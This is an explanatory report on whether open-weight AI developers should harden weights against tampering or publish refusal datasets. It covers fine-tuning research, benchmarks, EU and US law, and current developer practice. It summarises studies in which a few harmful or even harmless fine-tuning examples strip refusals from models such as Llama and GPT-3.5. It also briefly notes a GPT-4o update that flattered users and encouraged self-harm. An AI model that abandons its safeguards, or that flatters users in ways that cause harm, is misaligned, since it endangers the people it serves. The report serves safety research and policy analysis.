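# Whether open-weight AI developers should ship tamper-resistant weights or safety datasets for downstream use

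## How fine-tuning weakens safeguards, and who can intervene

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, store what it has learned. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish them, so that anyone may download, run and modify the model. These are called open-weight models, and well-known examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

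Before releasing a model, most developers train it to decline harmful requests. What it learns is stored in the same weights as its other abilities, so a person who changes the weights can change the refusals too, sometimes without noticing. Developers, the companies that host these models and the people who adapt them could each intervene, but they disagree about who should.

### Weights, fine-tuning and refusal training

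A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when the developer trains it on an enormous amount of text. Refusal training comes later. According to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), developers typically do this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers human raters prefer, or direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

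Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a smaller dataset. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its contracts, or a school on worked exercises. The training adjusts the weights to make the example answers as probable as possible. That goal doesn't cover refusals unless the examples include some. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), harmless fine-tuning can erode safeguards because the training rewards doing the task and does not penalize the loss of other behavior.

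Full fine-tuning can change every weight, which takes a lot of memory and leaves the user with a complete new copy of the model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which needs less memory and storage. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W₀, so the model computes with W₀ + BA. A matrix with 12,288 rows and columns holds about 151 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 4 (the width of the thin matrices) holds about 98,000. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the method cut the file that stores a customised version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Small firms and hobbyists could now afford to modify a large model and share the result as a small file.

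The developer loses control of an open-weight model once it is released. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. If a similar fault had appeared in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but every existing copy would have kept working as before.

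Developers also can't monitor how people use open-weight models on their own machines. The developer of a closed model sees the requests that reach its servers and can cut off a customer. An open-weight developer can publish a separate filter to check prompts and replies, but the user decides whether to run it. A safeguard that comes with every copy of the model must therefore be built into the weights, which fine-tuning changes.

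### What fine-tuning does to refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) made this problem widely known with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They tested two models with extensive refusal training, the open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune by uploading data. They compiled 330 harmful instructions based on Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies, 30 in each of 11 prohibited categories, and had GPT-4 rate every reply from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). Their harmfulness rate is the share of replies that scored 5.

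| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless general instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless general instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (harmless, images and text) | not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

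The starting rates differ slightly because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model. One run used only ten harmful examples and cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service, while refusal training uses thousands or millions of examples. None of the harmful test instructions appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the models had become more likely to comply with harmful instructions in general.

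Fine-tuning on harmless datasets weakened safeguards less, but this result is more awkward because the people who use such data aren't trying to remove safeguards. Refusals concerning malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more easily than others. Qi and colleagues concede that their ratings measure whether a reply is inappropriate, not how much real harm it could do. Both models they tested are now old.

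Later models show the same effect. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmless examples, and the share of harmful requests it answered unsafely rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. The same fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-7B's share from 7.3% to 63.6%. With a LoRA adapter, Llama's share was only 2.4% after 100 examples but reached 44.8% after 5,000.

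The headline number may be misleading because full fine-tuning also damaged the Llama model in general. Its score on MMLU, a broad four-option knowledge test, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after fine-tuning on 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to blind guessing. Few people would deploy such a model. The LoRA run on 5,000 examples is probably a better guide to practice, because the model kept nearly all of its knowledge (65.3% on MMLU) and still answered almost half of the harmful requests.

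Guo and colleagues also examined the fine-tuned model's internal activity. Signs of an impending refusal still built up in its middle and late layers, but the tendency to comply now overtook them. Copying the final layer's activity from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusing. In models fine-tuned on 100 examples, ten refusal examples were enough to bring unsafe answers back to zero. So fine-tuning seems to cut a link between recognising a harmful request and declining it. The model already had the harmful knowledge, and anyone who wants to restore the link can do so with few examples.

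Not every fine-tuned model loses its refusals. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, reports that training Llama-2-7B on a plain sentiment-classification dataset barely affected its harmfulness. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) reports mixed results from an audit of fine-tuned models published on Hugging Face. The audited models built on Llama-3.2-1B lost about 4.9 points of safety on average, though one was safer than its parent. Those built on Qwen3-1.7B showed no average loss.

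The sample was small and hand-picked, and it included deliberately altered models. The Llama average also includes the raw model from before instruction training, which never had the safeguards to lose. Without it, the average loss is closer to 3 points. Laboratory runs show how large the loss can be, but the typical published model may have lost much less. A user cannot tell how much a particular model has lost without testing it.

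### Accident and intent

Tampering here means any change to a model's weights or internal activity that weakens its safeguards. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) divides tampering by motive. It is accidental when someone adapts a model for a legitimate purpose and weakens its refusals as a side effect, and malicious when someone intends to remove them.

In an example of accidental weakening from Qi and colleagues, a company fine-tunes a model on lessons to make a tutoring chatbot for schoolchildren. The company trusts the original model's safeguards and never checks whether they survived. Bad data can also weaken safeguards. Huang and colleagues describe customers who collect training examples in the course of business and upload them without filtering out harmful ones. In their experiments, accuracy on the customer's own task hardly changed as the share of harmful data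 rose, so the usual check of whether the model does its job would not have revealed the problem.

Deliberate tampering is also common. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that a defence can at best make this laborious. Tamper resistance is therefore a matter of degree, which researchers measure in training steps, data or money.

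The distinction affects which remedy will work. The tutoring company would probably use a free set of refusal examples if one came with the model. Someone trying to remove the refusals will ignore the examples, so only a safeguard built into the weights can hinder them.

### Who can act, and when

Four parties matter. The developer trains the original model and releases the weights. A host runs fine-tuning or inference (use of the trained model) on its own machines for paying customers. In the usual arrangement described by Huang and colleagues, the hosted customer supplies the data and controls little else. The host chooses the training method and its settings, and can inspect, filter or add to the data. The self-hosting user controls the hardware and makes all these choices. Huang and colleagues had in mind companies such as OpenAI that fine-tune their own models. With open weights, the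 host is often a different firm from the developer and may have had no part in the refusal training it is supposed to preserve.

Hossain and colleagues sort defences by when they act. Before release, the developer can alter the training to make refusals harder to remove and keep dangerous material out of the pretraining text. Both measures shape the weights, so their effects are present in every copy.

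During fine-tuning, control passes to whoever runs the training. A host can screen the customer's data, limit how far the weights move, or mix in refusal examples. Qi and colleagues tried the last of these with partial success. The host can apply these measures to all its customers at once, including those who haven't thought about safety. A self-hosting user can take the same measures, but nobody can require them to.

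*SafeTune* (2026) is a software library for testing and repairing a model after fine-tuning. It is aimed at the person who did the fine-tuning, who is best placed to measure and repair the damage. Repair doesn't always require retraining. Han and Takahashi computed a small adapter once from the original Llama model and attached it to fine-tuned versions, which raised their average safety score by about 8.5 points, more than fine-tuning had lowered it. Hosts still have reasons not to repeat the full refusal training for each customer. Huang and colleagues note that it takes too much computing and may spoil the customisation that the customer paid for.

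Only safeguards added before release reach self-hosting users by default. Hossain and colleagues therefore concentrate on these defences, though the ones they tested mostly failed under determined attack. Refusal data is harder to classify, because the developer would prepare it before release but it has no effect until somebody else trains on it.

### Three measures

Claims about these defences rest largely on three tests. The first, StrongREJECT, measures how harmful a model's replies are. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built it because earlier tests tended to count any reply that was not a refusal as a success for the attacker, even when the reply was gibberish. It has 313 forbidden prompts in six categories. A second language model notes whether the reply is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each on a five-point scale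 converted to run from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, so a refusal always scores 0, as does a reply with nothing useful in it. A reply with full marks for being specific and half marks for being convincing scores 0.75. An average of 0.5 across all prompts can come from middling answers to every prompt, so it does not show that the model complied with half of them. Souly and colleagues compared automatic scores with human ratings and found that their scorer was off by 0.077 on average, while a simple search for refusal phrases was off by 0.580.

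*MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tests general knowledge and reasoning with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, from law to physics. Most questions have ten answer options, so guessing earns little more than 10%. If a model's score falls after a developer adds a safeguard, the drop measures part of the capability lost to that safeguard. A tampered model that has lost its general ability is not much use to a criminal, so Hossain and colleagues report the harm from an attack only where the MMLU-Pro score drops by no more than 10% from its starting value.

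WMDP-Bio, the biology part of *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), tests what a model knows, whether or not the model would share it. Its questions deliberately leave out the most dangerous facts and cover neighbouring or preparatory knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) counts 1,273 biology questions and lists scores between 78% and 86% for four recent open-weight models. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with a biological weapon. A high score is weaker evidence that it could help, because, as Li and colleagues point out, the model may be unable to combine what it knows. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) adds that other models could guess some of the answers from the options alone, and its tests include a stricter set of 868 questions that excludes the guessable ones.

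A developer about to publish a model can ship weights hardened against tampering, a model that never learned the dangerous material, or refusal data for others to train on, or it can leave safeguards to the hosts.

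## The case for a duty on developers, and what the law requires

The case for placing the burden on developers rests on five claims. Only the developer controls the training that comes before release. Safety work done once at that stage serves every later user. The developer knows what its refusal training contained, while others have to guess. It can't recall a model once people have copied it. The developer can also foresee that some of those people will modify the model. If all five claims hold, the argument goes, developers owe their users something sturdier than refusals that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken.

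### How well the premises hold

Control is the strongest of the five premises. Only the developer decides what goes into the pretraining text and how the refusal training works, and a school that wants a model with no knowledge of nerve agents can't go back and train one. Later parties can still add other protections, as Han and Takahashi did when they repaired fine-tuned Llama models with an adapter they computed themselves. So the developer has sole control of filtering and hardening, but not of safety in general. That control also doesn't guarantee that anything the developer does before release will survive what users do afterwards, which only tests can show.

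The claim about scale is also empirical. Suppose a developer spends $1 million on a safeguard and 10,000 companies fine-tune the model. The safeguard costs $100 per company, probably far less than any of them would pay to build its own. But if it makes the model a little worse at biology or harder to customise, all 10,000 companies are affected, including those whose fine-tuning would never have weakened the model's safety. The saving also depends on one safeguard withstanding 10,000 different kinds of fine-tuning.

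A model's developer and the companies that modify it each know things the other doesn't. The developer knows which requests it trained the model to refuse and how, while a tutoring company that wants to restore lost refusals has to reconstruct that policy from the model's behaviour. But the company knows that its users are children. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) argue in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that people who modify a model often lack information about how it works underneath, and that its original developer is unlikely to predict every modification. Because a developer can share what it knows, its knowledge of the model is at least as good a reason to require disclosure as to require tamper-resistant weights.

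Developers can't undo the release of open weights, so all of their precautions have to come before it. This matters most for rare and severe harms, where nobody wants to learn from the first accident. It also complicates hardening, because a hardened model has to face attacks that people invent years after its release, and if the hardening causes over-refusal, existing copies keep that fault.

An open-weight developer can foresee that somebody will weaken its model's safeguards, even if it can't foresee who or for what purpose. People choose open weights largely because they can modify them, and researchers have published evidence since 2023 that fine-tuning weakens refusals. Williams and colleagues cite a count of more than 900,000 models on Hugging Face, many of them apparently modified versions of others.

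The argument also assumes that some safeguard works without unacceptable drawbacks. The premises about control, irreversibility and foreseeability hold whatever the experiments show, but they don't make it reasonable to require a safeguard that fails within hours or ruins the model. The argument therefore depends on how long hardened weights resist attack, how much useful knowledge filtering removes, and whether refusal data protects a customised model without making it refuse harmless requests.

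### Who should bear the cost

Control, knowledge and foreseeability are also the usual tests for deciding who should carry a burden, and different parties can meet different tests. In the case of the tutoring chatbot, the developer controlled the refusal training, the host controlled the fine-tuning run, the company knew who would use the result, and all three could have foreseen trouble.

Law and economics offers a way to choose between them. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who could have prevented it at the lowest cost. The aim is to minimize the combined cost of accidents and precautions.

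*Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this reasoning to AI using an old example in which sparks from a steam train set fire to a farmer's crops. The railway could prevent the fires, but the farmer could also plant something less flammable, such as clover. If clover is the cheapest remedy, there is a case for leaving most of the loss with the farmer. According to a theorem of the economist Ronald Coase, the choice of who is liable doesn't affect efficiency if the two can bargain freely, because the liable party will pay the other to prevent the fires if the other can do so more cheaply. Such bargains are hard to make over open weights, because the developer doesn't know most of the people who download its model, and the eventual victim may never have dealt with either of them. The parties therefore probably won't bargain their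 way around the law's initial choice of who pays.

In a comment on *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, a reader argues that changing a design is often efficient when it guards against users' mistakes, but often not when it guards against malice. To guard against mistakes, the maker changes the design once and spares every user the effort of constant care. A malicious user, however, could avoid the harm simply by not causing it, while the designer has to defend in advance against an opponent who can study the defence and respond. Published weights are an extreme case because their defence is fixed at release.

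On this view the developer may well be the cheapest avoider of the tutoring company's accident, unless the host can prevent it for less. The cheapest avoider of deliberate tampering is the person who does it, but that person may be anonymous, penniless or indifferent to the law. Damages won't deter someone planning a biological attack. If the harm is large enough, a society may reasonably place part of the burden on a more expensive avoider, such as the developer, who will respond to it, provided the precaution works.

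### Four kinds of duty

A duty to harden is the most demanding thing one could ask of a developer, and the same premises can support lighter duties.

A duty could require developers to document what a model should refuse, how they trained it to refuse, and which kinds of fine-tuning are known to weaken those refusals. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes extensive safety documentation for the most advanced AI developers, modelled on practice in nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare. Outsiders could then verify safety claims and establish who is liable when harm occurs.

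A duty to test would go further. The developer would have to fine-tune its own model before release, both as a careless customer might and as an attacker might, and measure how much of its refusal behavior remains. A duty to supply materials would require it to publish resources that help others keep the model safe, such as reference refusal data, a safety dataset to mix into fine-tuning data, or tests to run after fine-tuning.

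It is easy to check whether a developer has tested its model or published a dataset, but harder to write a rule that requires hardening. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a rule requiring tamper-proof weights would amount to a ban on releasing them. The rule would have to either set a threshold, such as a minimum number of training steps or a minimum cost for an attack, or require only reasonable effort. A fixed threshold would soon go out of date as attacks improved and computing became cheaper. A reasonable-effort standard would leave courts to decide how much hardening is enough.

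### Upstream, downstream or neither

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI have set out the policy choices most fully. They define a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another organisation's model, whether by fine-tuning it or by building software around it that extends what it can do. These developers can remove safeguards or make a model more capable. Earlier research reviewed in the paper found that most of the enhancements it studied improved test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Making refusals harder to remove would not stop users from adding abilities in this way.

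The first option is to regulate downstream developers directly. They might have to register, document their changes, test the modified model, restore any safeguards they damaged and report incidents. A regulator could then act against the person who created the risk, and well-meaning companies would know what was required of them. But there are thousands of downstream developers, from individuals to multinationals. Compliance would be hardest for the small ones, and enforcement would be difficult. Some wouldn't know that they had disabled a safeguard.

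The second option is to make the original developer reduce the risks of later modification. This keeps the number of regulated companies small and builds on practices that several of them already follow. However, the regulator may be unable to act against a downstream developer who does something dangerous, and a nervous developer may forbid useful modifications along with harmful ones. A company might also set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the rules forbid the parent to do.

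Under the third option, governments pass no new rules on modification and rely on voluntary guidance and tort law, which lets people sue for harm. Tort law can deal with risks that no legislator foresaw, and it imposes costs only where harm has happened. But it develops slowly, and a claimant may struggle to prove what a developer did wrong inside a system that only the developer understands.

Williams and colleagues recommend that governments start now by issuing guidance. They expect that some regulation of original developers will be necessary, and say it should require developers to consider how others might modify their models, work out which modifications would raise risk to an unacceptable level, and add safeguards "where feasible and appropriate". They also recommend that governments watch the downstream market and prepare narrow duties for people who knowingly and significantly alter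 a regulated model's safeguards, or who have other reason to think they have created an unacceptable risk. These people would have to register and show that the modified model was still safe enough. Williams and colleagues suggest a possible exemption where the original developer has shown that its model couldn't pose an unacceptable risk even without its safeguards. A developer that kept dangerous material out of pretraining would have the best chance of showing that.

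Yet the paper also concedes that many of the upstream duties it lists would be "impractical for open models". Monitoring customers' modifications, restricting what they may change and vetting them beforehand all require control over access, which an open-weight developer gives up on release. The other four types of duty on the list can still apply: testing how modification affects risk, leaving a safety margin for likely changes, writing prohibitions into the licence and sharing information. Because a licence won't stop a criminal, an open-weight developer's duties would mostly be to test and to share information.

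The paper draws a similar lesson from other industries. In the United States, the maker of a food additive must supply directions that keep food producers within the limits for safe use. Anyone who wants to modify a certified aircraft must obtain a supplemental certificate showing that the whole aircraft remains safe. The additive rule would translate easily to open weights. The aircraft rule would be harder to apply because it depends on a regulator being able to find the modified aircraft. Williams and colleagues admit that verified cases of harm from modified models are surprisingly scarce, perhaps because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the harm. That scarcity weakens the case for an expensive duty, though less so for harms so severe that even one would be unacceptable.

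### The EU's AI Act

No major EU or US law in force in December 2026 expressly requires developers to harden open weights against tampering or publish refusal data. EU law comes closest, but only for the most powerful models.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a model's provider as the organisation that develops it and puts it on the market. Article 53 covers providers of general-purpose models. As a rule of thumb, these are models that can generate language, images or video and took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, their providers must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights and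 information on the model's architecture and use. That information doesn't have to cover the contents of the refusal training. The Act therefore doesn't even require providers of ordinary open-weight models to document safeguards for downstream users.

Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", with no open-source exemption. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The article doesn't mention fine-tuning. Hardening could count as one way of reducing risk, but it wouldn't free a model from the extra duties. In its guidelines on the scope of these obligations, the European Commission (2025) rejects the argument that a model's safeguards take it out of the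 systemic-risk class.

The most specific wording is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can follow to show that they comply. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code on systemic risk, requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", taking into account how the provider releases the model. Jailbreaking means using prompts to get round a model's refusals. The chapter counts vulnerability to the removal of guardrails as a source of systemic risk. Signatories must test whether their safeguards withstand fine-tuning attacks, to the extent that their case for release depends on those safeguards. When they test what a model can do, they must match the skill of its likely misusers. They may release a model only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable.

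For an open-weight developer this is nearly a duty of tamper resistance, but the chapter lets the developer choose how to meet it. The developer could harden the weights, show that the model isn't dangerous even without refusals, or decide not to publish the weights. The chapter's examples of safeguards include filtering training data, training the model to refuse, delaying the release of weights and offering tools that others can use to reduce risk. Refusal data would be an optional safeguard of the last kind. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under these rules, and a company that doesn't sign may show compliance in another way.

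People who modify a model rarely take on the provider's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, they do so only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The suggested threshold is more than a third of the compute used for the original training. Compute grows with the number of weights multiplied by the amount of training data. Full fine-tuning leaves the number of weights unchanged, so the modifier would need roughly a third as much data as the original developer, or 5 trillion tokens if the developer used 15 trillion. In Guo and colleagues' test, Llama lost most of its refusals after training on 100 examples, which is far below the threshold.

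Williams and colleagues had warned of this weakness in a compute threshold, which misses small amounts of fine-tuning that strip out safeguards. In its guidelines, the Commission justifies the threshold by arguing that above it, the original provider can't reasonably foresee how the systemic risk will change, so the modifier should be responsible for that risk. This implies that smaller changes remain foreseeable and stay within the original provider's risk assessment. The guidelines don't state that conclusion explicitly, and they don't bind the courts.

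The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, although models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. According to the CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the responsible office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and keeps its formal powers for cases where cooperation fails.

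One new rule does attach a duty to foreseeable misuse. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July and, from 2 December, bans certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains that the ban covers systems built for that purpose, as well as those where such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider hasn't taken reasonable and adequate safety measures. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes the ban as covering images, video and audio, so it will hardly affect developers of text models. It also applies to AI systems, meaning finished applications, and published weights are only a component of one. Still, the ban shows that legislators are willing to require safeguards against a particular foreseeable abuse without specifying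 the technique.

### Liability in Europe

Europe's revised Product Liability Directive instead applies after somebody has been harmed. It makes manufacturers pay for injury and damage caused by defective products, even without proof of fault, and explicitly treats software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it will apply to products that reach the market after that date. Courts must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether it is defective, which should help a claimant whose injury resulted from ordinary fine-tuning.

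Other provisions protect the developer. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, though a company that gives away weights to attract customers for its paid services may not qualify. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market counts as a manufacturer too. Whether a change is substantial depends partly on whether the original manufacturer's risk assessment foresaw it. A developer that plans carefully for fine-tuning may therefore find it harder to shift liability to the user, which could discourage such planning. No court has yet decided how this applies to a fine-tuned model.

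### California and US negligence law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a transparency law. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with fuller requirements for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. These larger companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also describe how they protect unreleased weights against theft and unauthorised modification. The law has no equivalent requirement for weights that a company chooses to release. It does not require a company to promise tamper-resistant weights, but the state could fine one that made that promise in its framework and broke it.

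Most American developers therefore answer chiefly to tort law. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* makes the same point about the most advanced AI in general. In a negligence case, the claimant must show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the injury. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, explains that courts look to precedent and expert opinion for guidance, and treat a failure to follow industry safety standards or customs as strong evidence of negligence. If few developers make their weights tamper-resistant, custom gives a claimant little help. If several large developers began to do so, a claimant could more easily argue that a developer that didn't was negligent.

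American judges sometimes express reasonable care as a formula, which Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. For an additional safeguard, P should be the amount by which it lowers the probability. Take some invented figures. Hardening costs $2 million, counting the lost performance, and the harm in question would cost $1 billion. If hardening cuts the chance of that harm from 0.5% to 0.4%, it saves $1 million on average, and a developer can reasonably do without it. If it cuts the chance to 0.2%, it saves $3 million and leaving it out is negligent. A safeguard that delays an attacker by an hour barely changes P. Nobody has reliable values for P or L here, but the formula shows why the legal question can't be separated from the experimental one.

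Causation is another obstacle. When a third party deliberately commits a crime, courts often hold that person solely responsible, unless the crime was a foreseeable result of the defendant's carelessness. Published research on fine-tuning makes it harder for a developer to argue that such a crime was unforeseeable.

Claimants may also turn to products liability. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, considers it one of the most promising approaches to AI harms because it focuses on defects in the product itself. Older cases about machinery suggest how courts might treat a safeguard that the customer removed. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine and a worker's hand was injured. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the altered design, even though there was evidence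 that it knew about the alteration. It had no duty to build a machine whose safety features nobody could circumvent. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), which concerned a meat grinder with its guard removed, the same court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn users about the danger of such a modification. Other states have different rules, and a model can lose its refusals without anyone intending to remove them. By analogy, though, these cases favour a duty to warn users and document the risks over a duty to make models resistant to tampering.

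### Developers beyond the law's reach

A duty binds only developers whom a regulator or court can reach, and the strongest open-weight models now come from China. On paper, the AI Act covers Chinese developers. Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The Commission's guidelines add that a developer who uploads a model to another party's online repository remains its provider.

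Under the guidelines, a developer can also avoid a provider's duties by clearly and unequivocally excluding use of its model in the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product for the European market, that company becomes the provider and takes on duties it is badly placed to meet, since it had no say in the pretraining or the refusal training.

Enforcement is the larger problem. The Commission can download and evaluate an open-weight model as easily as anyone else, but it may struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in Europe. An order to withdraw the model wouldn't affect copies already downloaded. American courts face similar difficulties with a foreign defendant who does no business in the United States.

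How much this weakens the case for a duty depends on the harm. A person who wants help with a weapon can choose the most capable model without hardening, so hardening only the American and European models would protect the public little unless they could do something dangerous that the others couldn't. The Code of Practice's rules against theft already follow this reasoning, since they don't require a company to guard a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. A duty might even make matters worse if hardened models were harder to customise and users therefore moved to unhardened ones.

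When weakening is accidental, the tutoring company isn't looking for the least protected model, so a safeguard in the one it chooses helps its pupils whatever a developer in Hangzhou does. Refusal data can be used more widely, because it isn't tied to its developer's weights. Someone fine-tuning a Qwen model in Ohio could mix in examples that an American developer had published, although they would reflect that developer's idea of what a model should refuse.

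## What open-weight developers ship now

Most developers are legally free to decide what they publish with a model. Nearly every large developer releases weights, some documentation and a licence, and several add a separate filter model that checks prompts and replies. Of the eight developers compared below, only Nvidia and Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle) publish much of the data used to train their models to refuse requests. None of the eight describes its released weights as tamper-resistant.

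### Filters, datasets and guides

The table covers each developer's best-known open releases since 2024.

| Developer | Separate filter model | Published safety training data | Rules on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (gpt-oss) | gpt-oss-safeguard | None | Apache 2.0 licence and a short usage policy |
| Meta (Llama) | Llama Guard | None | Own licence with a use policy built in |
| Google (Gemma) | ShieldGemma | None | Separate prohibited-use policy |
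| Nvidia (Nemotron) | Nemotron safety models | Yes | Own open licence |
| Ai2 (Tülu, Olmo) | WildGuard | Yes | Mostly Apache 2.0 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Qwen3Guard | None | Mostly Apache 2.0, with a policy on a separate page |
| DeepSeek | None | None | MIT licence or own agreement, depending on the model |
| Z.ai (GLM-5.3) | None | None | Own licence, close to MIT |

A filter model is usually a small language model that classifies text instead of conversing. An application sends it the user's prompt, and the filter labels it safe or unsafe, often with a category such as violence or fraud. If the prompt passes, the main model writes a reply, which the filter also labels. The application then shows or withholds the reply. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, also takes a written policy as input, so a company that tutors children could set stricter rules than a hospital.

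A filter has its own weights, so when the tutoring company fine-tunes its main model and unknowingly weakens the refusals, the filter is unchanged and can still catch many of the bad replies. The company pays for extra computing on every message, and the filter will sometimes block a harmless question or miss a harmful answer. But it needs no retraining, and it is a sensible second safeguard for someone who wants a safe product.

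A person intent on misuse can leave the filter out, which can make the system much less safe. In its own assessment of R1, published in *Nature* in 2025, DeepSeek rated the model alone, which is what people get when they download the weights, as moderately safe and the model with the company's risk-control system as much safer.

Published safety datasets contain either prompts and replies labelled for safety or requests paired with suitable replies. Nvidia's content-safety dataset is the first kind, with more than 30,000 labelled prompts and replies. The labels can teach a filter to recognise unsafe content, but a developer needs the second kind to teach a chatbot what to say instead. In 2024, Ai2 published the whole instruction-training mixture for its Tülu 3 models, about 939,000 examples, of which roughly 111,000 (12%) come from its safety and refusal datasets. Those datasets include harmless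 requests that resemble harmful ones, with helpful answers, to discourage over-refusal. One of Nvidia's post-training datasets has a safety portion of about 31,000 examples.

Anyone is therefore free to mix real refusal data into a fine-tuning run, though this may not work well. The tutoring company can't get the examples that OpenAI used for gpt-oss or Meta used for Llama, but it can use Ai2's. Developers seldom explain why they withhold this data. They may consider it commercially valuable, or fear that a large collection of harmful requests would help attackers.

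Meta and Google also publish guides for companies that build on their models, with advice on testing and filtering. A guide costs little to produce and may be all that a competent engineering team needs, but a small firm that doesn't suspect a problem is unlikely to read one.

### What model cards leave out

Developers usually document a model in a model card, the page that accompanies it on Hugging Face. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models as of 11 January 2026 and found that all but two had a card. Safety fields were present for 75.2% of the models and an explicit licence for 85.0%, but only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, which lists what users may not do with the model.

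The 75.2% figure is probably generous, because the analysis looked for safety-related keywords drawn from a US government risk framework, and a card can contain a keyword but almost no useful information. Chae and colleagues complain that many safety sections contain only a warning about possible harmful output, with no description of the tests, the failures or the conditions under which safeguards degrade. The tutoring company would want to know how many refusals remain after ordinary fine-tuning, which it can't learn from a general warning.

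Many model cards also omit where the model's safety behaviour came from. Developers often train a model partly on text written by another model, or on another model's judgements of good and bad answers. The new model may pick up the older one's refusal patterns, including any gaps, and downstream users usually can't tell from the card whether this has happened.

Download numbers explained less than 1% of the variation in how thoroughly model cards covered governance topics. Which developer made the model mattered a good deal, and Meta's and Google's cards used more safety terms than Qwen's. If customers were demanding better safety documentation, the most popular models would probably have it.

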